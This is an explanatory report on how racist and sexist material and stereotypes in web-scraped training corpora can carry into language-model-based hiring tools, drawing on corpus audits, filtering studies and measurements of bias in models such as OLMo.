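# How racist and sexist web content can bias AI hiring systems

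## How AI hiring tools work and where web text enters them

AI hiring tools sort, score or rank job applicants. Employers use them mostly at the start of recruitment, when they receive more résumés than they have time to read. Many of the newer tools run on language models, which learn to produce text by predicting the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. Much of that writing comes from the public web, and some of it is racist or sexist. A model may learn prejudiced associations from it along with grammar and general knowledge, and these associations could then affect who gets an interview.

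Bias here means a different outcome for equally qualified people because of their race or gender, whether the tool marks down women or men. Software can be biased without being given anyone's race or gender, because it can act on proxies, which are details that reveal race or gender without stating it. In their research survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023) point out that names and spoken languages on a CV can correlate heavily with a migration background. A program can act on such details without anyone intending it to. A raw difference in how often two groups get through doesn't establish bias, because the groups may differ in experience or training. Establishing bias requires comparing applicants who have the same qualifications and differ only in race or gender, which is hard to do with real applicants.

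Some scholars think this definition is too narrow. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Drage and Mackereth (2022) argue that race and gender are systems of power, which nobody can isolate on an application and remove. They add that hiring software helps to create the "ideal candidate" it is supposed to find. They have a point. Two applicants may have unequal résumés because earlier employers treated them unequally, and a tool that compares the résumés without error will pass that inequality on. The narrow definition misses this, but it describes a kind of bias that researchers can test for.

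Estimates of how many employers use these tools vary widely. SHRM, an American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. About 39% used AI somewhere in human resources, rising to 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees. These numbers are rough, because SHRM did not weight the sample and gives its size as both 1,908 and 1,722. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a poll of 1,000 American hiring managers by a company that sells résumé-writing software, 73% said they used AI in hiring decisions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) puts the share of US employers using AI to screen applicants at 90%, but names no survey. SHRM's figure is preferable, though it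 counts employers, not applicants. Large employers use AI more and presumably receive more applications, so the share of job seekers who encounter such a tool is probably above 27%.

### One application, step by step

Suppose someone applies to a large company for a job as a payroll accountant. The form may open with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spent much of 2025 asking employers how they automate recruitment, and its *Key findings* (2026) include these "kill questions", where a wrong answer ends the application. This step uses a fixed rule and no trained model, so web text doesn't affect it.

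Software then parses the résumé, turning the file into plain text and picking out employers, job titles, dates, skills and qualifications. Some parsers use hand-written rules or small specialised models, while others give the whole document to a language model. *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking* (2026) mentions one system, Smart-Hiring, that combines parsing, extraction of these details and matching in a single pipeline. Parsing errors can affect later steps, which may receive only what the parser kept.

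To match résumés to jobs, the tool uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a word or document, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The tool makes one list for the accountant's résumé and another for the job description, then measures how closely they point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in the two lists, divided by the product of the lists' geometric lengths. A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a result near 0 means the texts have little in common. Ordering résumés by this number is called similarity ranking.

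Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues (2026), in *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals*, describe a system in commercial use that works this way. A small embedding model from Alibaba turns each document into 1,024 numbers. The system computes the résumés' numbers in advance, filters candidates by location and recency, and selects the 150 or so whose numbers are closest to the vacancy's. If the accountant's résumé is not in that group, it does not reach the later stages.

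A second model then grades each of the 150 on eight points, including job title, seniority, certifications and how recently the candidate used a skill. This stage doesn't use a large language model, because calling one for every résumé would be slow and expensive. Instead, Chekin and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mini label 168,772 pairs of vacancies and résumés, then trained the smaller model to imitate those labels, which it does about 89% of the time on vacancies outside its training data. Any bias in the larger model's labels could pass to the smaller one, so an employer can't rule out a language model's influence just because a tool doesn't call one.

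Other tools use a language model to judge candidates directly. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a study built around the freelancing platform Malt, prompts Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to act as an expert in matching freelancers with projects and estimate the probability of hiring. The model scores profiles one at a time in the main experiment and ranks three against each other in a variant, since recruiters often compare candidates when choosing.

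A program that predicts text can also produce a score. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. Its ranking model is given an instruction, a query and a document, and predicts whether the answer to "does the document fit?" is "yes" or "no". The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so probabilities of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" give a score of 0.75. Because the score is based on a prediction of the next word, anything that makes "yes" slightly more likely after one résumé than after another will change the score.

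Many systems combine the two techniques, using embeddings to narrow a large pool with little computation and a language model to rank the remaining candidates. *ConFit v3*, a research system by Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to reorder the top 20 résumés for each job. Twenty résumés make a very long document, so the model ranks a handful at a time, starting at the bottom of the list and moving up a few places each time until it reaches the top. A second pass through the whole list raised the share of accepted candidates in the top ten from 64.7% to 67.1%. LinkedIn's job search works similarly for job seekers, retrieving openings by embedding and ranking them with a small language model, according to *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025).

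Finally, the application may reach a person. In the system described by Chekin and colleagues, a recruiter typically reviews about 50 of the 150 candidates and sees a grade on each point ("title: match", "skills: partial"). Other products give a written summary or only a recommendation. Recruiters seem to go along with what they see. They agreed with the software on 888 of the 927 grades on which they recorded a view. This is poor evidence that the grades were right, because the recruiters could see the software's answer and recorded views only on selected cases.

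The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO's *Introduction* to that report, this applied to 16 of the 37 employers it contacted, most of whom had thought otherwise. The regulator had picked companies that it already expected to be using such tools, so the proportion can't be generalized to all employers. The findings do show how a tool that a vendor sells as a decision aid can end up making the decisions, especially rejections.

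### Two ways in for web text

The models in this pipeline do most of their learning before they process any résumés. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, teaches a model to predict the next piece of text. It produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not yet follow instructions well. The later stages, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and to prefer some answers over others.

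Most companies don't publish their training data, so the clearest view comes from a model whose makers publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Two much smaller stages followed, one for skills such as mathematics and one for handling long documents. Post-training then used example answers to copy, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks with rewards for good results. For the larger model, the stages before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. *SwaFlow* (2026), a paper on a different kind of language model that reuses the Olmo 3 pretraining data, reports that 76% of that data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages.

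Embedding models are also shaped by pretraining text, although their output, a list of numbers, looks more neutral than a written verdict. Zhang and colleagues built theirs by further training Qwen3, Alibaba's general-purpose language model, to give matching texts similar numbers and mismatched texts different ones. Another Qwen3 model wrote about 150 million of the training pairs, for some tasks using documents from Qwen3's own pretraining data. The pretraining text therefore influences the embedding model through both the original Qwen3 model and the training pairs. Chekin and colleagues use this family of embedding models to pick their 150 candidates, and the re-ranker in *ConFit v3* is also a Qwen3 model. Ettinger and colleagues complain that the pretraining data is undisclosed for the open models other researchers build on, including Qwen3. Outsiders can therefore tell that pretraining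 text entered these two hiring tools, but not which text.

Web text can also enter a hiring tool after training, while the tool is assessing someone. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents when a question comes up and gives them to the model along with the question. In hiring, these documents may be profiles or pages about the applicant. The audits in the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) found tools that built databases of potential candidates from millions of people's profiles on job sites and social media. A LinkedIn vice-president told Computer Weekly that the company's Hiring Assistant, which IBM says runs on OpenAI's GPT, searches LinkedIn's own database of a billion members. Unlike training text, which affects how a model treats every applicant, a fetched page affects only the applicant it is about, or seems to be about, and in principle someone can look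 up afterwards what it contained.

### The employer's own records

The best-known case of a biased hiring program involved résumés rather than either kind of web text. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters on software that Amazon had been building since 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. His sources were five unnamed people familiar with the project. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Amazon had received these résumés over ten years, mostly from men.

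By 2015 Amazon had realised that the program did not treat men and women alike when rating candidates for technical jobs. It penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon edited the program to ignore the terms it had found, but had no guarantee that it wouldn't discriminate through other terms. The program also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the program's recommendations but didn't rely on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

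Amazon's program learned from the company's own files, so cleaning up web text would not have helped. Writers sometimes cite it as a case of web data biasing hiring software, an easy mistake to make because Dastin's story says the team wanted a program that could crawl the web to find people worth recruiting. The program would have used the web only to look for candidates. The same week as Dastin's story, the ACLU (the American Civil Liberties Union) correctly explained that software told to find résumés like the ones it already has will reproduce the existing workforce.

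Fabris and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which decisions at each stage of hiring become data for the next round, so later software learns from examples of success that include few people from groups the employer once turned away.

Current tools can draw on both web text and hiring records, which makes the cause of a biased result harder to find. *ConFit v3* starts with a pretrained language model. Yu and colleagues trained it on rankings by another company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, keeping only those that ranked the candidate the employer had accepted at the top. They then trained it on a hiring company's records of who was accepted and who was rejected. Both steps use the employer's past choice as the right answer. Yet in many of the cases the model found hardest, Yu and colleagues saw candidates who appeared stronger than the person accepted, perhaps because they had never applied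 for that job. The rankings improved after the hard cases were removed. If a tool trained this way favoured men, the cause might be the pretraining text, the other model's rankings or the old hiring decisions, and its list of candidates would look the same in each case.

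## Racist and sexist content in web-scraped training data

The pretraining text is by far the largest body of material among these possible causes, and usually the hardest to examine. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a web archive that releases a new snapshot about every month. The snapshot from late 2020 held 2.6 billion pages. Companies and research groups turn these snapshots into a web-scraped corpus, the text a model trains on.

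### From web crawl to corpus

Building training data from the web starts with a crawler, which copies the pages. Software extracts the text from each page's code, and another program removes duplicates so that an article on a thousand sites doesn't count a thousand times. Filters then discard pages that look like spam, abuse or poor writing. Finally, the builders mix the remaining text with other material, such as books and Wikipedia.

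These steps remove most of the text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports the losses for C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from a single snapshot containing 1.1 billion English documents. Removing very short pages, placeholder text and lines without closing punctuation left 395 million documents, and a list of forbidden words removed another 30 million. For GPT-3, OpenAI reduced 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, which made up 60% of the model's training mix.

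The text that survives can be racist or sexist in three ways. Some pages express open hatred or degrade people sexually. A much larger amount of ordinary text repeats stereotypes without hostile language. Some groups and dialects also hardly appear. Filters that delete hateful pages can't easily remove stereotypes spread across millions of otherwise harmless pages, and they may make the rare groups and dialects even rarer.

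### Open hatred and degrading sexual material

Estimates of how much hateful text these corpora contain range from about 0.05% to nearly 18% of documents, mostly because researchers count different things. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) examined about 5.8 million pages from the late-2020 snapshot. HateSonar, a detector trained on posts from Twitter and web forums, flagged 4.02% of them, and DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media, flagged 5.24%. A search for phrases from a list of hateful terms found at least one on 17.78% of pages, three or more on 6.38%, and ten or more on 1.16%.

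The phrase count is so high because it ignores context. It includes court reports that quote a slur and pages that use a listed word in an innocent sense, and a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. The detectors consider the wording as a whole, but they were trained on short posts and may misjudge long pages. Luccioni and Viviano set the threshold at three hits because of the false alarms, which brings the phrase count close to the detectors' figures.

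The methods also flagged different pages. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were from pornographic sites and mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups, while HateSonar flagged debates about racial supremacy. The familiar figure of 4 to 5% therefore does not measure a single well-defined category of content.

More recently, researchers have tried to separate pages that promote hatred from pages that only discuss it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to classify a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer and much larger open corpus from the company Hugging Face.

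| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote hatred or violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Discuss hatred or violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Contain harmful sexual material | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Discuss sexual topics neutrally | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Pages that discuss hatred or violence outnumber pages that promote it by at least six to one, so a detector that mistakes discussion for promotion can give a figure several times too high. GPT-4 Omni caught only 61% of the hateful pages in a test set that specialists had labelled, but allowing for misses at that rate would raise FineWeb's 0.3% only to about 0.5%. The narrower definition and the different labeller probably explain most of the drop from 4 or 5%. Better filtering can't explain it, since the raw crawl scores as low as the filtered corpora.

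The newest estimate comes from Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), who studied Dolma, the open corpus behind the first Olmo models, in *Beyond the pale*. They drew 200,000 documents at random and asked several language models whether each one met a definition of extremist speech. GPT-4o mini rechecked the positives, and Mattheis, who specialises in extremism, closely read 30 of those that remained. Ten contained extremist narratives, nine of them right-wing, and another six were hate speech. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate from this that about one document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful. Excluding computer code, Dolma has roughly 5 billion documents, so it would contain some 250,000 such documents even if the estimate were ten times too high.

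Nikolaev and Mattheis call their figure a lower bound because they couldn't recheck the documents that the models had passed. They also based it on only thirty texts. None of the three definitions they used mentions sex or gender, and a page that merely belittles women at work would probably not count.

Blocking a few notorious sites would remove little of this material. The openly extremist sites in the sample supplied one document each, and more came from comments on message boards and general information sites. Still, five documents came from Kiwi Farms, a notorious discussion board that the builders could easily have excluded.

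These estimates all rest on samples. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) showed that researchers can search an entire open corpus. They indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, FineWeb's multilingual successor, and searched it for entries from a dictionary of slurs and insults. Most searches took a fraction of a second. The number of hits doesn't measure how common abuse is, though, because a match isn't necessarily abusive. For a rude German phrase meaning "shut up", the top results included a joke encyclopedia and a shop selling a band's souvenir mug.

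An overall percentage can also hide the kind of content that appears with a particular group's name. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, audited LAION-400M, a set of about 414 million captioned images from pages in Common Crawl. The dataset's makers had put the share of sexual or otherwise unsuitable images below 1%. Yet searches for "Asian", "aunty", "Latina" and "Black woman" returned images from pornographic sites.

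The search software might have caused this, so Birhane and colleagues also counted words in the captions and web addresses. They found a term from a short list of sexual words in 34.1% of the 34,516 entries captioned "Desi" (South Asian) and 28.2% of the 37,769 captioned "Latina". The list included "hot" and "adult", which must have matched some entries that weren't sexual. Image sets like this one train image models rather than models that read résumés, but the captions come from the same web crawl as much of the text used to train language models.

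### Stereotypes in ordinary text

If nearly every nurse in a corpus is a woman, the corpus contains a stereotype, even though each sentence about a female nurse is harmless on its own. Researchers have to measure this kind of stereotype by counting which words appear near which groups, because the percentage of stereotyped pages would mean little.

Dodge and colleagues collected the positive and negative words from every paragraph in C4 that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". Near "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap shrank to 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles. Some of it may reflect news about wars, since the count measures tone, not whether a passage is fair. Even so, removing every hateful page would leave most of the gap, because it also appears in a newspaper that any quality filter would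 keep.

Respectable sources are also imbalanced. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) lists the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often: seven American presidents, two figures in Christianity, and the British monarch, who is the only woman. Most Wikipedia editors are men, as are most users of Reddit, whose recommended links OpenAI used to choose pages for GPT-2.

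### Missing people and dialects

Web text comes disproportionately from people and organisations in a few rich countries. Dodge and colleagues found that C4 contained only 0.03% as many web addresses hosted in Nigeria as in the United States, though many Nigerian sites may use servers abroad.

African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans use, also hardly appears. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a dialect classifier on 12 open corpora. It identified this variety in 0.12% of documents in Dolma, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.01% in DCLM, another large open corpus drawn from Common Crawl.

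The true shares may be lower still. Three native speakers checked samples from C4 and found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts that the classifier had picked out. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. In the filtered version of C4, the annotators thought 51% of the texts that did have such features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were social media posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell things.

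The annotators also judged that about a quarter of the dialect texts in filtered C4 reinforced stereotypes, but this is weak evidence because they agreed with one another no more often than expected by chance.

The amount of dialect text on the web is a poor measure of how much Black people wrote, since many Black Americans publish in standard English. Nearly all résumés use standard English, so the shortage of dialect text seems more likely to matter when a hiring tool assesses an applicant's speech or informal writing.

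### What filters remove

The simplest filter is a block-list of web addresses or words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes an address list with about 3.7 million adult entries, from a collection that schools use to restrict internet access. The word list for C4 began as a way to keep obscene suggestions out of a search engine, and a single listed word, such as "sex", was enough to remove a whole document.

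Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law and politics. The list removed 42% of the documents that a classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive.

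The dialect figures come from the same classifier that Deas and colleagues later found unreliable. Some of the removed text labeled "African American English" was probably song lyrics or lists of search terms, and the removal rate for everyday writing could be well below 42%. The direction of the effect still looks sound, because Deas and colleagues used separate software to detect 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as "he be driving", and found that all 17 were rarer after block-list filtering.

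Toxicity classifiers learn from labelled examples and score each page on more than single words. Dataset builders then discard pages that score above some cutoff. The classifiers detect pornography much more reliably than hatred. Mendu and colleagues trained one on about 253,000 pages labelled by GPT-4 Omni. It found 88% of the pages labelled as harmful sexual material but only 44% of those labelled hateful.

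Harmful sexual material falls from 2.2% of pages in the raw crawl to 0.5% in C4, while the share of pages promoting hatred doesn't fall. Luccioni and Viviano got a similar result when they ranked pages by how well a model of high-quality text, such as Wikipedia, could predict them. The least predictable third had over seven times as many pages with three or more sexual phrases as the most predictable third, but the hate speech detector DELIMIT flagged almost equal shares of the two groups as hateful, 5.66% and 5.77%.

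Quality classifiers are supposed to find good writing. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which learned to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random pages in Common Crawl. The classifier adds up weights for the words and word pairs in each new page, then converts the total into a probability that the page belongs with the first group. A page can therefore score badly just because its wording is conversational.

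When Gururangan and colleagues applied the classifier to articles from American high-school newspapers, schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. The individual effects were small. For example, a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of local adults with a degree was associated with a one-point increase in the average score. These results are better evidence about class and place than about race, because the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect when the researchers added them to the analysis. The classifier also scored unreliable news sites about as highly as reliable ones.

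Deas and colleagues tested for racial bias more directly by running 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages. Thirteen were more likely to remove texts classified as African American Language than those classified as White Mainstream English. But the study used texts that the dialect classifier had labeled with at least 80% confidence, and the native speakers had found dialect features in fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range, so some of the texts the filters removed may have been junk.

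What remains in a training corpus depends heavily on which filters its builders choose. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) compared ten filters on websites whose owners described themselves. One set of rules removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers' sites and 16% of pages from counsellors' sites. The researchers didn't measure race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages. The builders of RefinedWeb and the original Dolma used no quality filters, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), and whether such filters help remains an open question. FineWeb-Edu, by contrast, keeps only highly educational pages, and Deas and colleagues classified just 0.0009% of its documents as African American Language.

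### What outsiders cannot see

All these measurements come from corpora that anyone can download. Deas and colleagues point out that the corpora behind GPT-4o, Llama 3 and similar models are closed to outside researchers. Lucy and colleagues note that companies' descriptions of their filters are sometimes missing or too vague to reproduce the filters exactly. Outsiders generally can't tell which pages a company kept, what scores or words led it to drop the rest, how heavily it weighted each source, or what private and licensed text it added.

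Nikolaev and Mattheis think it highly probable that most general-purpose models have trained on documents that are also in Dolma, because most of Dolma comes from Common Crawl and other widely used collections. That is a reasonable guess about ordinary web pages but a weaker one about hateful pages, which a company's undisclosed filters may have removed.

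## How a language model learns associations from that text

Pretraining repeats the same procedure trillions of times across all the pages a company keeps. The model receives part of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training software compares those probabilities with the token that follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable next time.

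A language model can learn that engineers are usually "he" without being told so, because the association improves its predictions. Suppose that many passages contain "The engineer said that" followed by a pronoun, and that the pronoun is "he" six times out of seven and "she" otherwise. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave "he" and "she" equal probability would have a penalty of 1 bit per sentence. A model that gave "he" a probability of six sevenths would average 0.59 bits, the lowest possible for this text. Prediction is the model's only task, so it learns the association when training works as intended.

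### Measuring an association

Some of that preference for "he" arises because much written text mentions men more often than women, rather than from anything specific to engineers. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) found in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* that male terms made up 2.07% of a 100-million-word training corpus and female terms 1.03%. At that ratio, "he" is a better guess than "she" after almost any job title.

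Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this. It compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here P(a) is the share of sentences containing the first word, P(b) is the share containing the second, and P(a and b) is the share containing both. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and each additional bit doubles that rate.

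In an invented corpus of a million sentences, "engineer" appears in 1,000, "he" in 100,000 and "she" in 50,000. If the words were unrelated, a tenth of the "engineer" sentences, or 100, would contain "he", and a twentieth, or 50, would contain "she". The actual counts are 300 for "he" and 50 for "she". The score is therefore log₂(300/100), or 1.58 bits, for "he" and log₂(50/50), or 0, for "she".

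The corpus contains a stereotype even though "she" appears near "engineer" as often as chance predicts, because "he" appears there three times as often as chance predicts. In the raw counts, "he" appears near "engineer" six times as often as "she" does. Men are mentioned twice as often overall, and the association with engineering accounts for the remaining factor of three.

A language model learns from whole passages and doesn't keep a table of these scores. It can tell "she hired an engineer" from "she is an engineer", which a simple count can't. PMI describes the pattern in the text, so researchers need separate tests to find out whether a model has learned it.

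### Early evidence from word embeddings

The first such tests used embeddings of single words, which a program builds from the words that usually appear near each one. Bolukbasi and colleagues identified the link between gender and occupation in 2016. Their paper is named after an analogy that an embedding completed: "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker."

The same year, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, introduced a more general method, the Word Embedding Association Test. It uses two groups of target words, X and Y, such as white-sounding and Black-sounding names, and two groups of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score, using the cosine similarity that hiring tools use to match résumés to jobs:

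s(w, A, B) = average cosine(w, words in A) − average cosine(w, words in B)

The size of the effect is the difference between the two groups of targets, in standard deviations:

d = [average s over X − average s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

In an embedding trained on web text, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50 out of a possible 2. White-sounding names were closer to pleasant words than Black-sounding names were, with an effect size of 1.41. They also tested names from a 2004 experiment in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names. With those names, the effect size was 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant words.

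The researchers used closeness to pleasant words as a stand-in for an invitation to interview. That is a big assumption, since the pleasant words included "rainbow" and "sunrise", which have little to do with hiring. The test also systematically overestimates bias, according to a 2019 proof cited in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024). The direction of the racial result is better supported than its size. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports the same pattern for racial names using larger word lists, but no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names.

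Some of the associations in these embeddings were accurate. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues could recover the actual proportion of women in various American occupations from the same lists of numbers. But an association can be correct about a workforce and still be a bad basis for judging one applicant, whose qualifications are listed in the application.

### Occupations in Dolma and in OLMo's output

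Embeddings showed that a web corpus could produce such associations, but not how closely a full language model's writing follows its own training text. That comparison requires a model with a public training corpus. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using OLMo 7B, an early Olmo model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from Dolma.

The researchers chose 220 occupations and sampled 100,000 Dolma documents for each. They split the documents into sentences and counted the male words ("he", "father") and female words ("she", "mother") in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%. For most occupations, the share of female words was lower than women's share of the jobs in American employment statistics, so who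 holds which job doesn't fully explain the imbalance in the corpus.

The figure of 28 partly reflects the method. Thaler and colleagues used raw shares, without correcting for how often the text mentions men overall. If male words are twice as common as female words, an occupation with no link to gender will come out 67% male. Their list also includes "actor", "waiter" and "headmaster", although a different word is often used for women in these jobs, and a sentence about a nurse and "his" patient counts as male even if "his" doesn't refer to the nurse. Many of the other 192 occupations may therefore have no association with men. This matters less for the comparison with the model, because the model learns from the uncorrected text.

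To measure the model's output, Thaler and colleagues wrote 23 openings for it to continue. Five were flattering, five were unflattering and thirteen were neutral, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". For each occupation and opening, they generated 50 continuations at each of four levels of randomness, for a total of about a million texts. They kept only the texts that used words for just one gender and calculated the share that used female words.

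Occupations with few women in Dolma also had few women in the output. The correlation was strong for every kind of opening and every setting, so it doesn't depend on one particular wording.

Thaler and colleagues also report that the model "amplified" the bias, meaning that women appeared even less often in its output than in the training text, by 8.5 percentage points on average. The drop was 15.7 points for farming, fishing and forestry and 14.1 points for installation and repair, but women's share rose by 2.7 points in cleaning jobs. Some of the gap may be due to the method, because the researchers discarded output texts that mention both genders but did not apply that rule when counting Dolma.

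Two later, post-trained versions of the model wrote about women more often than the corpus does, by 10.5 points in one case and 27.1 in the other. The post-training data may explain part of this. The example answers used to train the first version were 61% male and 39% female, much closer to balance than Dolma. The second version was also trained to favor preferred answers over rejected ones, and the preferred answers were more balanced. However, the later versions can't be compared directly with the base model, because they received questions and it received unfinished sentences. Women remained relatively rare in male-dominated occupations, even where their share had risen.

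### When the associations appear

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked how models learn associations by testing more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The checkpoints came from three sizes of OLMo 2, the older open model family Pythia, and sets of small models trained from different random starting points or on different text.

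Researchers have measured bias in language models with two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. A pair might describe Italians as lazy in one sentence and diligent in the other. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each sentence and adjust for length. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence is more probable, so 50% is supposed to be neutral. A revised version of CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs covering ten kinds of bias, and StereoSet has 2,106 covering four. Models normally score well above 50%. *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 72% for gender and 65% for race on StereoSet.

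The smallest OLMo 2 model, with about a billion parameters, acquired its bias in the first 130,000 training steps, or 6.8% of pretraining. Yahia and colleagues define acquisition as the period when the bias score rises most sharply. The score levelled off at about the same time as the model's scores on general language tests, and it stayed fairly steady through the rest of pretraining and all later training. Much of the rise came early in the acquisition period. In a run with more frequent checkpoints, the overall CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% before training to 54% after 5,000 steps and 58% after 20,000, about 1% of the way through pretraining.

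An untrained model has learned no stereotypes, so it should score 50%, but this one started at 46%, with 21% on the pairs about religion and 57% on those about gender. The scores must therefore also reflect features of the sentences unrelated to prejudice, such as the length or spelling of the words that differ. For gender, the rise from 57% to 63% over those 20,000 steps is better evidence of learning than the score's distance from 50%.

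Yahia and colleagues then checked whether the model's preferences matched its training text. For each pair, they calculated the PMI between the group and the stereotyped word, and between the group and the alternative, counting words as appearing together if they were within 40 words of each other. Subtracting the second score from the first shows which word is more strongly linked with the group in the corpus. For the Italian example, the result would be positive if "Italy" were more strongly linked with "lazy" than with "diligent".

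Common words and long sentences could create a false match between PMI difference and model bias. To remove their influence, the researchers ranked the pairs by each measure, used regression to take out whatever word frequency and sentence length could predict, and correlated what was left. This partial rank correlation was absent before training, became consistently positive from step 2,000 on both collections, and then stayed roughly stable in OLMo 2. Pythia, which was trained on a different corpus, showed the same pattern. Most kinds of bias showed the correlation separately, so no single kind was responsible for it.

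One explanation is that stereotypes are frequent word patterns, which a model learns along with the other frequent patterns that make it fluent. This fits the timing, since models learn stereotypes as they become fluent. The timing also suggests that stopping training early enough to avoid the stereotypes would leave a model unable to write.

### Changing the training text

If the associations come from the text, different text should produce different associations. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of about a billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens with the same settings but a different selection of data, which they call a recipe. These are some of the overall bias scores:

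| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Dolma without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| C4 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| DCLM | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| DCLM, top 10% by a quality classifier | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| DCLM, top 3% by an educational-content classifier | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| RefinedWeb with other Common Crawl text | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| The same, top 10% by a quality classifier | 59.8% | 63.7% |

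Each score has a margin of error of a little over 2 percentage points. Leaving out Reddit, which people often blame for offensive training data, made almost no difference overall. It moved the gender scores closer to neutral on both sets of sentences, but it moved the race scores closer to neutral on one set and further from it on the other.

Quality filters had mixed effects too. Keeping the top tenth of documents raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by nearly 2 for another, while the StereoSet score rose for both. Keeping only the most educational 3% of DCLM brought the largest improvement, cutting the CrowS-Pairs score by 7 points but the StereoSet score by only 2. Such a filter can have drawbacks that neither collection measures, such as the near-absence of African American Language from FineWeb-Edu.

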